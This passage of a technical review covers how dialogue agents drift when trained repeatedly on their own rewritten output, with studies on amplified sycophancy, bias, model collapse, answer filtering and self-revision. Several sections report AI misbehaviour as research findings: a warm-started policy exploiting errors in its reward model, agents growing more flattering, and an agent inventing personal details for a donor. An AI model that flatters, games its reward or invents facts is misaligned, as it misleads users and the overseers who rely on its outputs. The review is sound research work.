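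By the tenth round the text was largely incoherent, so the classifier was labelling material quite unlike the news articles it had learned from. A close reading of one example does support an earlier shift, since an article critical of Donald Trump's immigration policy had turned into praise of his character by the fourth round. The 2024 version reported that keeping some human articles in every round stopped the drift, but the published version reports that bias kept growing even when the decline in quality was brought under control.

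Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, compared warm starts and restarts directly. They trained a model with 0.5 billion parameters on 27,752 human-written biographies, then on biographies it had generated itself. In one version the model continued the first 30 tokens of a real biography, and in the other it wrote a whole biography after seeing three examples. The table shows how much the model's recognition of professions differed between men and women, with higher numbers meaning more bias.

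| Rounds on generated text | Continuations, restart | Continuations, warm start | Whole biographies, restart | Whole biographies, warm start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 |
| 1 | 17.5 | 15.8 | 16.4 | 16.4 |
| 2 | 17.4 | 15.4 | 16.4 | 18.8 |
| 3 | 14.2 | 15.9 | 18.2 | 15.6 |
| 4 | 18.3 | 20.4 | 19.7 | 13.9 |
| 5 | 17.9 | 19.4 | 18.9 | 13.5 |

Proskurina and colleagues conclude that the effect is stronger with a warm start. Their results for continuations support this: a second measure of bias also rose from 0.51 to 1.02 with a warm start, but only to 0.66 with restarts. For whole biographies, the warm-started model ended almost where it began. By then its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, had fallen from 42 to 25 per cent, the level of guessing, so the smaller gap may only mean that the model had become worse at everything. The results also vary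 by several points between rounds, so small differences are weak evidence.

The first round is more informative. With continuations and a warm start, the bias measure rose by almost 3 points while the MMLU score barely changed, so a developer watching for a decline in general ability would not have noticed the problem in time. Restarts gave limited protection, and most of the increase with continuations came in the first round.

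These results are compatible with those of Roe and colleagues if copying moves a model towards its own leanings, as Ren and colleagues argue from iterated learning. A planted trait runs against the original model's leanings and tends to fade, whereas an existing bias is part of them. But the studies also differ in model size, dataset size and how they measure bias, and none compares planted and existing traits in the same experiment. If the explanation is right, restarting a dialogue loop from the original model would remove habits acquired along the way but keep any flattery the original model already had.

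### When the judge also learns

In the DPO experiments, the latest model's answer was always labelled as the better one, regardless of its content. A better judge might correct a bad habit in later rounds. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested this over four rounds of reinforcement learning in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. In each round, the policy generated new pairs of answers, a large "gold" reward model labelled them in place of human raters, and a much smaller reward model was trained on the labels. The policy then trained against the small model, and the gold model's scores measured whether the policy had really improved.

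Restarting the policy from the original model in each round was the most robust choice. The warm-started policy exploited errors in the small reward model in the second round, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds, even though the reward model kept receiving new labels. A restarted policy with the same method of selecting labels improved every round.

Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to lost variety, because after long training the policy rarely produces the alternatives that a corrected judge would favour. A third option, which starts each round from a mixture of the previous round's starting and finishing weights, improved steadily but did not perform as well as restarting and could not recover the worst runs.

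The policy had only 410 million parameters and an almost negligible KL penalty, which probably made the damage worse than it would be in practice. The result still matters for a dialogue loop because fresh ratings can correct the judge without repairing the agent, which may also need to go back to an earlier version. But restarting means the agent has to relearn every real improvement from the data in each round.

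### When users' beliefs join the loop

Users' beliefs can strengthen too. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a model learns people's beliefs, repeats them with apparent authority, and later learns the strengthened beliefs from the same people. Each user treats the model's answers as independent evidence, although those answers partly reflect what that user and others told it. The group therefore counts the same evidence repeatedly and can become certain of something false.

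In their mathematical version, one model and N − 1 users estimate an unknown number. The model gives each user's stated belief a weight λ₁, users give the model's belief a weight λ₂, and users also make their own noisy observations. The group settles on a false value if

(N − 1)·λ₁·λ₂ > 1.

With 100 users, the condition is met if both weights are above 0.1. This threshold is low because the model adds up its users' confidence. If the model instead averages their confidence, giving each user a weight of 1/(N − 1), the condition becomes λ₂ > 1, and users would have to trust the model's belief more than their own.

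Qiu and colleagues also used GPT-4.1-nano to simulate 100 people. In each round, each simulated person consulted an "authority" that had read everyone's opinions, then revised their own. On all four topics, the group ended near one extreme. The simulation involved no training, and the simulated people received no new evidence about the topic.

Qiu and colleagues' evidence from real users comes from WildChat, where they measured how varied users' messages were on moral, political and religious subjects. The trend turned downwards at each of three dates when the site switched to a new version of GPT. Over the whole period, however, variety fell among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Qiu and colleagues say they aren't certain what caused the drops. A new version differs from the old one in many ways besides having learned from more recent users.

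The hypothesis suggests one way the preference that Roe and colleagues built into their DPO experiments could arise. People who already tend to reward flattery might get used to a flattering agent and then rate an ordinary one as cold. If a hindsight controller treats their reactions as evidence of what went wrong, it will rewrite turns to match what they now expect. Restarting the agent would not undo this, because the users' expectations would have changed.

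### Which kind of training hindsight regeneration resembles

Hindsight regeneration is closest to preference training, because it compares a rewritten turn with the original and the judge will often favour the rewrite. It also includes some copying, since Hong and colleagues' method trains a model to imitate the pooled conversations before the learned values steer it. Unlike in the DPO experiments, the hindsight controller writes the preferred turn.

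The same derivation shows why this matters. Suppose the controller is a fixed model whose log-odds of flattering lie h above the original agent's, the agent starts each round warm, and the judge prefers every rewrite. If the rejected turns come from the latest agent, then

x_{k+1} = x_k + m·(h − x_k).

The agent's rate of flattery approaches the controller's and levels off there. If m = 0.5 and the controller flatters 40 per cent of the time, an agent that starts at 20 per cent reaches 39 per cent after five rounds.

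The limit disappears if the developer keeps using the original speakers' turns as the rejected ones, because each round then adds the same m·h. The agent reaches 74 per cent after five rounds, far beyond the controller. The same happens if the agent acts as its own controller and always makes its rewrites more flattering than usual by the same amount h. Rewriting the latest agent's own turns with a separate, unchanging controller is therefore the safest of these arrangements.

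A judge that gives flattering rewrites lower scores would reverse the direction of drift. According to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, the initial direction depends on whether answers that endorse the user's belief receive a higher average reward than other answers. A developer can check this before training. In the paper's computational experiments, reward gaps between the two kinds of answers were common.

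Removing flattering turns from the data may not keep a model from learning sycophancy. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that preference training can pass on a teacher model's sycophancy even when the training data are neutral. A controller might likewise pass on its own sycophancy through rewrites that contain no flattery.

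The experiments by Roe and colleagues don't settle whether a flattering dialogue agent would become more flattering when trained on its own output. They tested sycophancy only under supervised fine-tuning, not DPO, where other traits grew most reliably. Most of their DPO runs used 40 to 160 pairs per round, so they don't show what would happen with a large and varied set of conversations.

Twelve single-turn questions are also weak evidence of how an agent behaves in a conversation. The sycophancy questions mostly describe plainly bad plans, such as drinking only beer instead of water. An agent could criticize those plans and still give in when a user objects for the third time, or slowly come to agree that the user's sister is to blame for a quarrel. A slightly more flattering first reply also changes what the user says next, so a small shift in a single-turn score could correspond to a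 larger shift by the tenth message.

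## Which data survives each round

After each round of hindsight regeneration, the developer has to choose what to train on next from the original human conversations, the agent's latest ones and rewritten versions of both. Keeping old data limits how far random errors build up over rounds. Checking new data can keep out systematic errors, but only those the check can detect.

### Replacing old data or adding to it

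A generative model that trains repeatedly on its own output can lose quality and variety, which researchers call model collapse. The simplest example is a bell curve. A program draws *n* numbers from the curve, fits a new curve to them, draws the next *n* numbers from the new curve, and so on. On average the fitted curve is slightly too narrow, because the program measures the spread around the sample's own mean instead of the true one. The expected variance after *k* rounds is

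E[v_k] = (1 − 1/n)^k · v_0.

With n = 100, about 61 per cent of the variance remains after 50 rounds on average. A few runs that keep much more variance raise this average, and half of all runs keep less than about 36 per cent. The centre of the distribution also shifts, typically by 0.63 of the original standard deviation. With n = 1,000, 95 per cent of the variance remains on average, so larger samples slow the loss without stopping it.

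Keeping some original data does stop it. The table extends the calculation to three other policies, again with n = 100. In the second and third rows, the original numbers are fresh draws from the first curve.

| Data used in each round | Expected variance left after 50 rounds (per cent) | In the long run (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Latest batch only | 61 | 0 |
| 1 original number in every 100 | 74 | 66 |
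| 10 original numbers in every 100 | 95 | 95 |
| Everything so far, including the originals | 98 | 98 |

When the program keeps everything, the *k*-th batch makes up 1/k of the data when it is added, so its random error adds to the variance of the centre in proportion to 1/k². These terms have a finite sum (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … ≈ 1.64), so the variance stays bounded however many rounds follow.

Rare behaviour disappears first. If one support conversation in 100 contains a helpful joke, a random sample of 100 conversations has a 37 per cent chance of containing none. An agent that learns only from a sample without such jokes may never joke again, and its successors may not either.

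Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues made the problem widely known in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), where they concluded that indiscriminate training on generated content causes irreversible defects. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that the outcome depends on whether generated data replaces the original data. When generated data accumulated alongside the original data, the error stayed bounded.

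### What newer work adds

The same loop arises when developers repeatedly fine-tune a pretrained model (*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, 2026), so the results are relevant to dialogue agents. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) argues that under pure replacement a bell curve collapses at any sample size, and that even 1 per cent of real data changes the outcome. The table supports both points. But the paper's lower bound on the damage grows with the square of the number of rounds, which is hard to reconcile with the calculation above, where the damage depends on the number of rounds divided by *n*.

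A survey in *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that mixing in as little as 0.1 per cent of synthetic data can stop a model from improving further. This is compatible with the bounded error that Gerstgrasser and colleagues found, because error can stay bounded without falling.

Most of this theory concerns random errors from finite samples. *Sampler Drift and Learning Error in Self-Distilled Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Han, 2026) studies a loop in which the generating step itself distorts the data. Masked diffusion models fill in several words of an answer at once, choosing each separately, which weakens the connections between the words. The loop therefore drifts even if every model learns its training data perfectly.

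Han trained two models of this kind for four rounds on their own answers to school mathematics questions. When the models filled in words at random positions, the marker that ends an answer moved in one of them from position 199 to position 47 on average, with text continuing after it. Han then repeated the run with half of each training set taken from the original model's answers, written one token at a time. This preserved most of the statistical connection between words, but the end marker still moved to position 61. The original data therefore protected the connection between words much better than the marker's position, although this was a single run and the "real" data also came from a model.

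Hindsight regeneration also changes the data in a consistent direction, because the controller exists to rewrite turns. The bell curve therefore describes what the loop loses by chance better than it describes what the controller adds.

### Keeping only answers that pass a check

In self-training on problems with known answers, the model writes solutions, a program checks their final answers against an answer key, and the next model trains only on the solutions that match. STaR (2022) tries each question once per round, while ReST-EM (2023) samples several solutions to each question and keeps every correct one.

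A little arithmetic shows what a check has to achieve. Suppose it accepts a share *t* of the right answers and a share *f* of the wrong ones. Then

odds of a right answer after filtering = odds before × t/f.

If 30 per cent of answers are right, and the check accepts 80 per cent of right answers and 40 per cent of wrong ones, the filtered data are 46 per cent right. If the check accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate, filtering doesn't raise the share of right answers, however strict it is. The check must accept right answers more often than the generator's plausible mistakes. When one model both generates and checks the answers, it may accept the errors it tends to make. Any error that it accepts more often than right answers becomes more common each round.

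Even an answer key checks only the final answer, so ReST-EM can easily keep a solution with poor reasoning. On a multiple-choice question with four options, ten random guesses have a 94 per cent chance of including at least one right answer.

Filtering also changes which questions remain. If a model solves 90 per cent of easy questions and 10 per cent of hard ones, and attempts equal numbers of both, nine in ten of the solutions it keeps are for easy questions. *Better, Faster* (Zhong, Ding and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called HSIR to correct this imbalance. HSIR uses the answer key to search failed attempts for a point where the model had already reached the right answer, then cuts the attempt there and has the model write its final answer. It also discards repetitive solutions.

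The table shows the average accuracy (per cent) of three small models on medical exam questions and school mathematics. Each round restarted from the original model and included 1,000 worked examples from a stronger model.

| Method | Before self-training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STaR | 62.4 | 64.3 | 65.1 | 64.8 |
| ReST-EM | 62.4 | 67.2 | 69.0 | 69.7 |
| HSIR | 62.4 | 69.2 | 70.7 | 71.3 |

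Zhong and colleagues extended the run from three to five rounds only for the smallest model on the medical questions. STaR and ReST-EM improved and then got worse, while HSIR kept improving, but by less each round. They suggest that the other two methods overfitted to easy questions. That fits a one-round test on the same model and questions, in which recovering failed attempts raised accuracy from 41.6 per cent with ReST-EM to 44.5, and also discarding repetitive solutions raised it to 45.3.

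A filter can also hide damage outside the task it checks. In another experiment, Zhong and colleagues used warm-started preference training on right and wrong solutions to school mathematics problems. The largest model's mathematics score stayed between 91 and 92 per cent for three rounds, while its score on the medical questions fell from 52.6 to 48.4 and then 41.3. With data selected by HSIR, the medical score stayed at about 53.5.

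Han found a similar blind spot within a single task. When the diffusion model trained only on answers that a program had scored as correct, its measured accuracy rose from 13.5 to 21.7 per cent over four rounds. But the program checked the whole answer window, including text after the end marker. In the text before the marker alone, accuracy fell from 12.9 to 1.6 per cent. With a more practical method of filling in words, filtering kept accuracy from falling, but the answers became more alike.

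### When the model checks itself

In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model can improve without an answer key. The model had to work out which people in a puzzle always tell the truth and which always lie. It wrote several solutions and judged each one repeatedly. If a large enough share of the verdicts on a solution agreed, that solution counted as right or wrong, and the model then trained to prefer the solutions it had judged right.

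In a second version, which is closer to hindsight regeneration, the model revised a solution it had judged wrong until it judged the result right, and was then trained to prefer the revision. All training puzzles had two or three people, and the test puzzles had two to eight. The table shows accuracy (per cent) after one round for models with 1, 4 and 12 billion parameters. The second row uses the best setting for each model.

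| Source of the training signal | 1 billion | 4 billion | 12 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 7.8 | 31.0 | 47.5 |
| The model's own verdicts | 8.4 | 40.7 | 51.1 |
| The model's own revisions | 7.8 | 42.2 | 52.8 |
| Answer key | 12.5 | 46.6 | 53.6 |

The smallest model barely gained, and three of its four settings made it worse. Random guessing would score about 7.1 per cent on this test, so the model had hardly any ability to judge. It often made correct solutions wrong when it revised them. The largest model's revisions were nearly as useful as an answer key.

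Each additional round helped the 4-billion-parameter model less. Its best score rose from 40.7 per cent after one round to 43.3 after two and 44.1 after three. Of the four settings tried in the third round, the other three scored below 43.3. When the second round used the answer key instead, the score was 53.2 per cent.

The training mostly made existing abilities more reliable, since it hardly changed the share of puzzles a model could solve at least once in 32 attempts. Gains were smaller when Qi and colleagues trained on a broader set of problems, including proofs that no program could check. The 4-billion-parameter model then gained 1.6 points on a standard mathematics test and 2.9 on word problems with tables, and lost 0.2 on school mathematics. Qi and colleagues think the model could not reliably detect plausible but flawed reasoning, which would be an even greater problem in conversation.

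### A model that also writes the questions

*On-Policy Self-Training* (Sick, Hoyer and colleagues, 2026) also removed the human questions. Given only a topic name such as "Abstract Algebra", a small Gemma model writes a question, an explanation and an answer. The teacher reads all three, while the student reads only the question and learns to match the teacher's predictions. The teacher is a moving average of the student, and it also writes each new batch of questions.

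Two filters decide which questions remain. The first keeps a question only if the model reaches its own answer again in a fresh prompt, and once more after rewording the question. The second discards questions that the student already answers the same way every time. Without filters, the model scored 42.7 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. The first filter raised this to 45.4 and the second to 47.7.

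Accuracy rose from 37.5 per cent to 43.1 after three rounds and 47.7 after seven, then was 46.2 after both 12 and 20. The fall after the seventh round is about twice the typical variation between training runs, so it may be real, but accuracy then levelled off well above its starting point. Choosing to stop after seven rounds required a test with known answers. Sick and colleagues leave stopping rules that don't need such answers to future work.

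The model produced those scores without reasoning first. When it could reason, it already scored 69.9 per cent before training, and training added only 1.2 points. Much of the larger gain without reasoning may therefore come from the model learning to skip the reasoning for answers it could already work out.

Wrong answers did surprisingly little damage to the loop. With the filters off, Sick and colleagues replaced three-quarters of the generated answers with wrong ones. Accuracy fell by 1.9 points when the teacher was shown the answers, compared with 5.7 points when the student was trained to copy them. A teacher can disregard an implausible hint, but this protects less against consistent mistakes, which are likely to be plausible to the teacher. As Sick and colleagues acknowledge, such mistakes also pass the first filter, because it tests whether the model's answers agree with each other.

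### A second model as the checker

A second model can help filter the data because it may not make the same mistakes as the first. Ding's AgentHER relabels failed runs of web tasks with goals that the runs did achieve. GPT-4o-mini proposes the new goal, and Qwen2.5-72B, a model from another developer, then checks it against the recorded run. An example is normally kept only if both models are sufficiently confident that the run achieves the goal. GPT-4o-mini gets up to three attempts to propose a goal.

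Human raters found 10 invalid labels among 169 (5.9 per cent) with one judge and 4 among 137 (2.9 per cent) with two, a difference that chance could explain in samples this small. The trained agent's success rate was 25.7 per cent with one judge, 26.0 with two judges from the same model, and 26.5 with two from different models. It is plausible that a second judge helps, but using a different model for it added only half a percentage point.

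Requiring a minimum confidence mattered more. Without it, 15 per cent of the labels were invalid and success fell to 22.3 per cent. But raters considered 12 of 31 rejected labels valid, so the requirement also discards good data. If a judge is less confident about unusual conversations, this kind of filter will remove a larger share of them than of ordinary ones.

### Checks for conversations

A developer can measure how well a judge separates good conversations from bad ones, even though dialogue has no answer key. With the counselling data, the developer could hide people's final distress ratings, have the judge accept or reject each conversation, and calculate t/f. If the judge accepted 80 per cent of the conversations that helped and 60 per cent of those that didn't, filtering would raise the share of helpful conversations only from 50 to 57 per cent. t/f could be even lower for imagined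 conversations, where the simulated user may sound relieved whatever the agent does.

A program or a second model can detect some faults without judging anyone's feelings. It can check claims about the charity against known facts and look for repeated questions, contradictions and invented personal details. These checks would have caught the agent that told a donor it had children, but they can't determine whether a reply comforted anyone.

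The first filter of Sick and colleagues also has a counterpart in dialogue. A developer could use forward models from different developers to generate several continuations after a new turn, and keep the turn only if it usually leads to a better outcome than the original. Turns that exploit a fault shared by all the forward models would still pass. A majority vote on the reply's wording would be a mistake, because many different replies can help a distressed person and a vote would favour the most ordinary one.

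Filtering by outcome creates the same imbalance as in mathematics. If mildly upset users nearly always feel better and severely upset users rarely do, the successful conversations will mostly involve mildly upset users. The agent may then learn to treat everyone as mildly upset. Comparing different replies to the same opening avoids this, because the user is equally upset before each reply. It also uses conversations that went badly, and using them helped the charity agent avoid becoming pushy.

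### What the original conversations protect

Keeping human conversations in every round preserves ways of speaking and reacting that the agent's own data might lose by chance. These conversations also include scores from real people. A developer can also train the forward model only on human conversations, so that the simulated partner doesn't learn from earlier simulated partners.

The originals are less effective against a controller that always shifts replies in the same direction. Suppose its rewritten replies are always five words longer than the latest agent's, and each new agent matches the average length in its training data. If each agent trains only on the latest rewrites, replies are 50 words longer than the originals after ten rounds. If one conversation in five is always an original, as in the charity experiment, the increase is 18 words after ten rounds and approaches a limit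 of 20.

If the developer instead keeps everything and adds four rewritten conversations per original in each round, replies are 13 words longer after ten rounds. This is better at first, but the originals' share of the data falls from 20 per cent after one round to about 2 per cent after ten. Length keeps growing slowly without limit, passing 20 extra words after more than 40 rounds. Accumulation limits random error because errors in different directions partly cancel, but errors in the same direction keep adding up. Giving the originals a fixed share of the training weight limits both kinds of error.

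The original conversations can't correct the judge's score for a turn they don't contain, however large their share of the data. If every human supporter gave early advice, for example, the originals don't show how a real person would react to a question at that point. The same is true of situations that only the agent creates, such as a conversation in which it has already asked four questions in a row. The originals also preserve the human speakers' faults, including any false claims they made to raise money. A few new conversations with people in each round would supply the missing reactions, especially if the developer chose openings where the agent now behaves differently from the original speakers.

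## Repeated revision without retraining

Researchers can separate the effect of rewriting from the effect of training by having a model revise the same text or answer repeatedly with its weights unchanged. Under a fixed instruction, the wording can settle within a few passes. Whether the content improves depends on how often the model corrects mistakes and how often it replaces correct content with errors.

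### Fixing wrong answers and breaking right ones

Suppose each pass fixes a wrong answer with probability *f* and breaks a right one with probability *b*. If p_t is the share of right answers after *t* passes, then

p_{t+1} = (1 − b)·p_t + f·(1 − p_t).

This is the earlier error recursion with γ = f + b and ν = b. Accuracy converges to f/(f + b) whatever its starting value, and each pass multiplies the distance from that level by 1 − f − b. With f = 0.2 and b = 0.1, the level is 67 per cent. Over three passes, accuracy that starts at 40 per cent rises to 48, 54 and 58, while accuracy that starts at 80 per cent falls to 76, 73 and 71. Revision is less likely to help when the first answers are more accurate. If they are 95 per cent accurate, the fix rate has to be more than 19 times the break rate for revision to raise accuracy.

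Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derived this formula in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* and tested it on eight older models, including GPT-4 Turbo. They measured both rates in a single pass, and the resulting curve closely matched accuracy over five passes. When they changed the initial accuracy, the model still converged to the same final accuracy.

*MarkovScale* (2026) uses the same two states and calls them a deliberate simplification. This can mislead when some questions are easier to fix than others. Suppose a test has equal numbers of two kinds of question, and the model starts with half of each kind right. Every pass breaks 10 per cent of right answers, but it fixes 40 per cent of wrong answers to the first kind and none to the second. The average fix rate in the first pass is 20 per cent, so the formula predicts that accuracy will rise from 50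 to 67 per cent. Instead, accuracy peaks at 56.5 per cent after two passes, is below 50 by the tenth and settles at 40, so an experiment that stopped after five passes would show only the start of the decline.

### What one pass does in newer models

In 2024, Huang and colleagues reported that language models often failed to correct their reasoning without outside feedback, and sometimes changed right answers to wrong ones. Xu and colleagues observed a similar decline that year. Results for newer models are more mixed.

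Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, asked five models to revise their answers once, with no outside feedback. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, did the same with 29 open-weight models. The table gives percentages for a few of their tests. The first four rows are from Stav and colleagues, and the last two are from Zhang. The last column is the level that the two-state formula predicts, which neither study measured.

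| Model and task | Accuracy before | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers broken | Accuracy after one pass | Predicted limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1, logical formulas | 78.6 | 68 | 0.5 | 92.7 | 99 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, multiple-choice reasoning | 84.0 | 25 | 3.5 | 85.1 | 88 |
| DeepSeek V3.1, multiple-choice reasoning | 39.0 | 11 | 8 | 42.8 | 58 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, multiple-choice reasoning | 35.0 | 20 | 38 | 34.5 | 34 |
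| Llama-3.1-8B, school mathematics | 17.4 | 35 | 19 | 43.0 | 65 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, yes-or-no questions | 89.3 | 35 | 5 | 88.2 | 87 |

The two Llama models corrected the same share of their wrong answers. The smaller one changed right answers to wrong ones more than three times as often as the larger one, yet its accuracy rose 26 points. The larger one lost a point because its accuracy started above its limit. Claude Haiku's accuracy hardly changed, although a quarter of its answers switched between right and wrong.

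Revision worked best on logical formulas, where a model can check a proposed solution against every condition. In the reasoning tests, Stav and colleagues also found larger gains on the types of question that two other models had rated easier to verify. Claude Haiku did worse after revision in Codenames, a game of one-word clues, and replaced its first clue in about 99 per cent of turns. Comforting replies are more like these clues than like logical formulas, because they are hard to verify.

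Revision lowered accuracy in 39 of Zhang's 82 combinations of model and task. Zhang also compared five ways of asking 11 models to reconsider their answers to yes-or-no questions. All five reduced average accuracy, but a neutral request reduced it least, and forceful requests to switch answers introduced more errors than they corrected. Hong and colleagues' prompt for the hindsight controller likewise presupposed that every conversation had three faults.

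### Revision compared with starting again

A model can also ignore its old answer and try again. In the two-state formula, a fresh attempt that succeeds with probability *p* has f = p and b = 1 − p, so accuracy stays at *p* however many times the model tries. Revising the old answer is worth doing only if it gives accuracy higher than *p*.

In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) made this comparison with five models, and also had people revise their answers under the same instructions. In a mathematics task with four options, revision was no better than a fresh attempt for four models and slightly worse for the fifth, Claude 3.5. Average human accuracy rose from 83 to 88 per cent with revision. For two newer models, accuracy on this task fell slightly, from 96.8 to 96.4 per cent for GPT-5-mini and from 84.2 to 83.1 per cent for GPT-5.2. Tao and colleagues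 also ran up to five passes with two of the original models, and almost all of any gain came from the first pass.

All five models got worse at a more subjective task, estimating a film reviewer's rating from the text of the review. Claude 3.5's average squared error rose from 1.59 to 2.06, while the human average fell from 2.43 to 2.00. Tao and colleagues suggest that the models drifted towards the ratings they give by default. Part of the decline came from the prompt, which asked the model to agree or disagree with an earlier rating. Asking it to revise only after finding a specific error reduced the decline but did not eliminate it.

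Tao and colleagues seem to overstate their conclusion that revision can't reduce uncertainty about the right answer without outside information. Stav and colleagues' models improved by checking their own work, and in Tao and colleagues' own results, Claude 3.5 gained about 2 points over fresh attempts on questions about the order of events. The conclusion fits judgments about feelings better, because a model has nothing to check those against.

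When a hindsight controller first rewrites a turn, it has outside information from the real user's reaction. If it then revises its own replacement, the only reaction to the new turn is one simulated by a forward model. The first rewrite is therefore the most likely to help.

### Mistakes that survive

In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2026) distinguished noticing an error from fixing it. Three older models attempted 500 school mathematics problems, and Li then tested them on the ones they got wrong.

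| Model | Errors | Noticed (per cent) | Fixed in one pass (per cent) | Fixed within three rounds (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 168 | 82 | 27 | 68 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 148 | 10 | 29 | 61 |
| DeepSeek | 30 | 57 | 17 | 20 |

Models that noticed more of their errors did not reliably fix more of them. Claude 3 Haiku recognised only a tenth of its errors but fixed as many as GPT-3.5, probably because solving a problem again can correct a mistake by luck. If each round had the same independent chance of success as the first pass, three rounds would fix 61 per cent of GPT-3.5's errors, 64 per cent of Claude's and 42 per cent of DeepSeek's. Li measured figures close to the first two, but DeepSeek fixed only half as many errors as this calculation predicts.

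Li's explanation is that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors. Calculation slips made up 62 per cent of GPT-3.5's errors and 22 per cent of DeepSeek's. DeepSeek's errors more often came from misreading the problem or reasoning badly. The evidence is weak, because DeepSeek made only 30 errors and the models classified their own mistakes. The experiment also started only from wrong answers, so it measures *f* but not *b*.

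If the same holds for dialogue, early passes would remove repeated questions and contradictions but leave misunderstandings of what the user wanted. The fix rate would then fall with each pass, as in the example with two kinds of question.

### When the old mistake stays in view

A wrong answer in the prompt can mislead a reviser, as it misled the teacher in self-distillation. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models difficult problems, either alone or with a wrong solution to check first. On problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, solved 51.9 per cent without a wrong solution and 17.5 per cent after reading one. Gemini 3 Pro scored 98.8 per cent in both conditions, but on the following year's competition the wrong solutions lowered its score by about 4 points.

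Cheng and colleagues then had GPT-OSS-20B revise its own answers repeatedly, and its accuracy gradually declined. When they instead had it solve each problem several times independently and took the most common answer, accuracy rose steadily with the number of attempts.

Under the two-state formula, if GPT-OSS-20B fixed 17.5 per cent of its wrong answers, it could make at most 16 per cent of its right ones wrong and still match the 51.9 per cent accuracy it reached by starting fresh.

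Warning the models that the solution was wrong did not remove the effect. Cheng and colleagues compared the structure of solutions to a number puzzle and found that attempts made after reading a wrong solution still resembled it more than attempts made without seeing it did. They also trained GPT-OSS-20B to start over whenever it judged a draft to be wrong. This raised its score after reading a wrong solution from 17.5 to 40.6 per cent, but the model then made less use of correct drafts.

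A hindsight controller normally reads the turn it is replacing, so its new turn may keep the structure of the old one. In the invented support conversation, it might soften the advice to ring the sister instead of asking the question the user needed. A developer could test this by giving a second controller only the opening and a short note on what the user turned out to need, then comparing the two replacements.

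### Wording that settles

Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, asked GPT-5.5 to improve 50 abstracts of machine-learning papers ten times in a row. They measured each pass by the edit distance, the number of characters that have to change, as a share of the text's length. With the usual randomness in word choice, the average change in pass *t* (counting from zero) followed

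Δ_t ≈ 0.0585·e^(−0.923t) + 0.007.

The first term shrinks by about 60 per cent per pass, which leaves edits of roughly 0.7 per cent. At temperature 0, where the model always picks the most probable next token, the average change fell from 5.9 per cent in the first pass to 0.03 per cent in the last. Every text went through a pass that changed nothing, after 2.6 passes on average. But four of the 50 still changed in the final pass, so an unchanged pass didn't guarantee that later passes would also leave the text unchanged.

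Gemini 3.5 Flash compared the versions of ten abstracts and preferred the last version of each. The average clarity score it gave rose from 4.0 to 5.0 out of 5, and it found no change of meaning. The sample is small, and only one model judged it. The task also favoured convergence, because the abstracts were already polished and GPT-5.5 was instructed to preserve every claim, method, result and number, whereas a hindsight controller has to change what a turn does.

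Detail can disappear even when a model is supposed to preserve it. *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (2026) had an unchanged model rephrase medical notes five times, each time starting from the previous version. The notes remained equally useful for predicting whether a patient would return to hospital, but gradually became less useful for assigning diagnosis codes, which depend on fine detail. In two-state terms, *f* is close to zero for a lost detail, because a later pass can't recover what the text no longer contains.

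Varied instructions do more damage. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, gave 19 models pairs of opposite edits, such as splitting an accounts ledger by category and then merging it again, so a perfect editor would return the original document. After 20 edits, the three best models had lost about a quarter of the content on average, scoring 80.9 per cent (Gemini 3.1 Pro), 73.1 per cent (Claude 4.6 Opus) and 71.5 per cent (GPT-5.4). In a longer run, GPT-5.4's score fell to 58.7 per cent after 100 edits, and the losses had slowed but not stopped.

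Laban and colleagues attribute about 80 per cent of this loss to rare, large errors, in which a single pair of edits lowered the score by at least 10 points. Early scores were also poor predictors of later ones. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 both scored about 91 after two edits, but after 20 GPT-5 scored 48 and Kimi K2.5 scored 64. Repeating the same edit did less damage than rotating through different ones, which helps to explain why the abstracts settled and these documents did not. Repeated rewriting of a conversation may fall between these two cases, because the instruction stays the same while the controller picks different turns to replace.

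### Models that rewrite their own instructions

In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six models edit their own system prompt, the instructions a model reads before each conversation. Each model began with an empty prompt, drafted one, tried it out in test conversations, and then adopted it, drafted another or signaled that it was finished. Stroganov asked for a better version in some runs, asked for a happier one in others, and set no goal in the rest. Each model had nine runs, for 54 in total.

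Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped in all 18 of their runs, usually within three versions. GPT-4o stopped in one of nine. Stroganov extended one GPT-4o run to 101 versions, and it still didn't stop. Claude Opus rejected 72 per cent of its own drafts, whereas GPT-4o rejected under 4 per cent.

To find out whether the later versions were better, Stroganov took test questions from the runs whose instructions called for improvement and generated new answers under consecutive versions of the prompt. The same model judged the two answers without being shown which version produced each. Stroganov counted a verdict only if it stayed the same when the answers swapped places.

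| Model | Newer version better | Older version better | No reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
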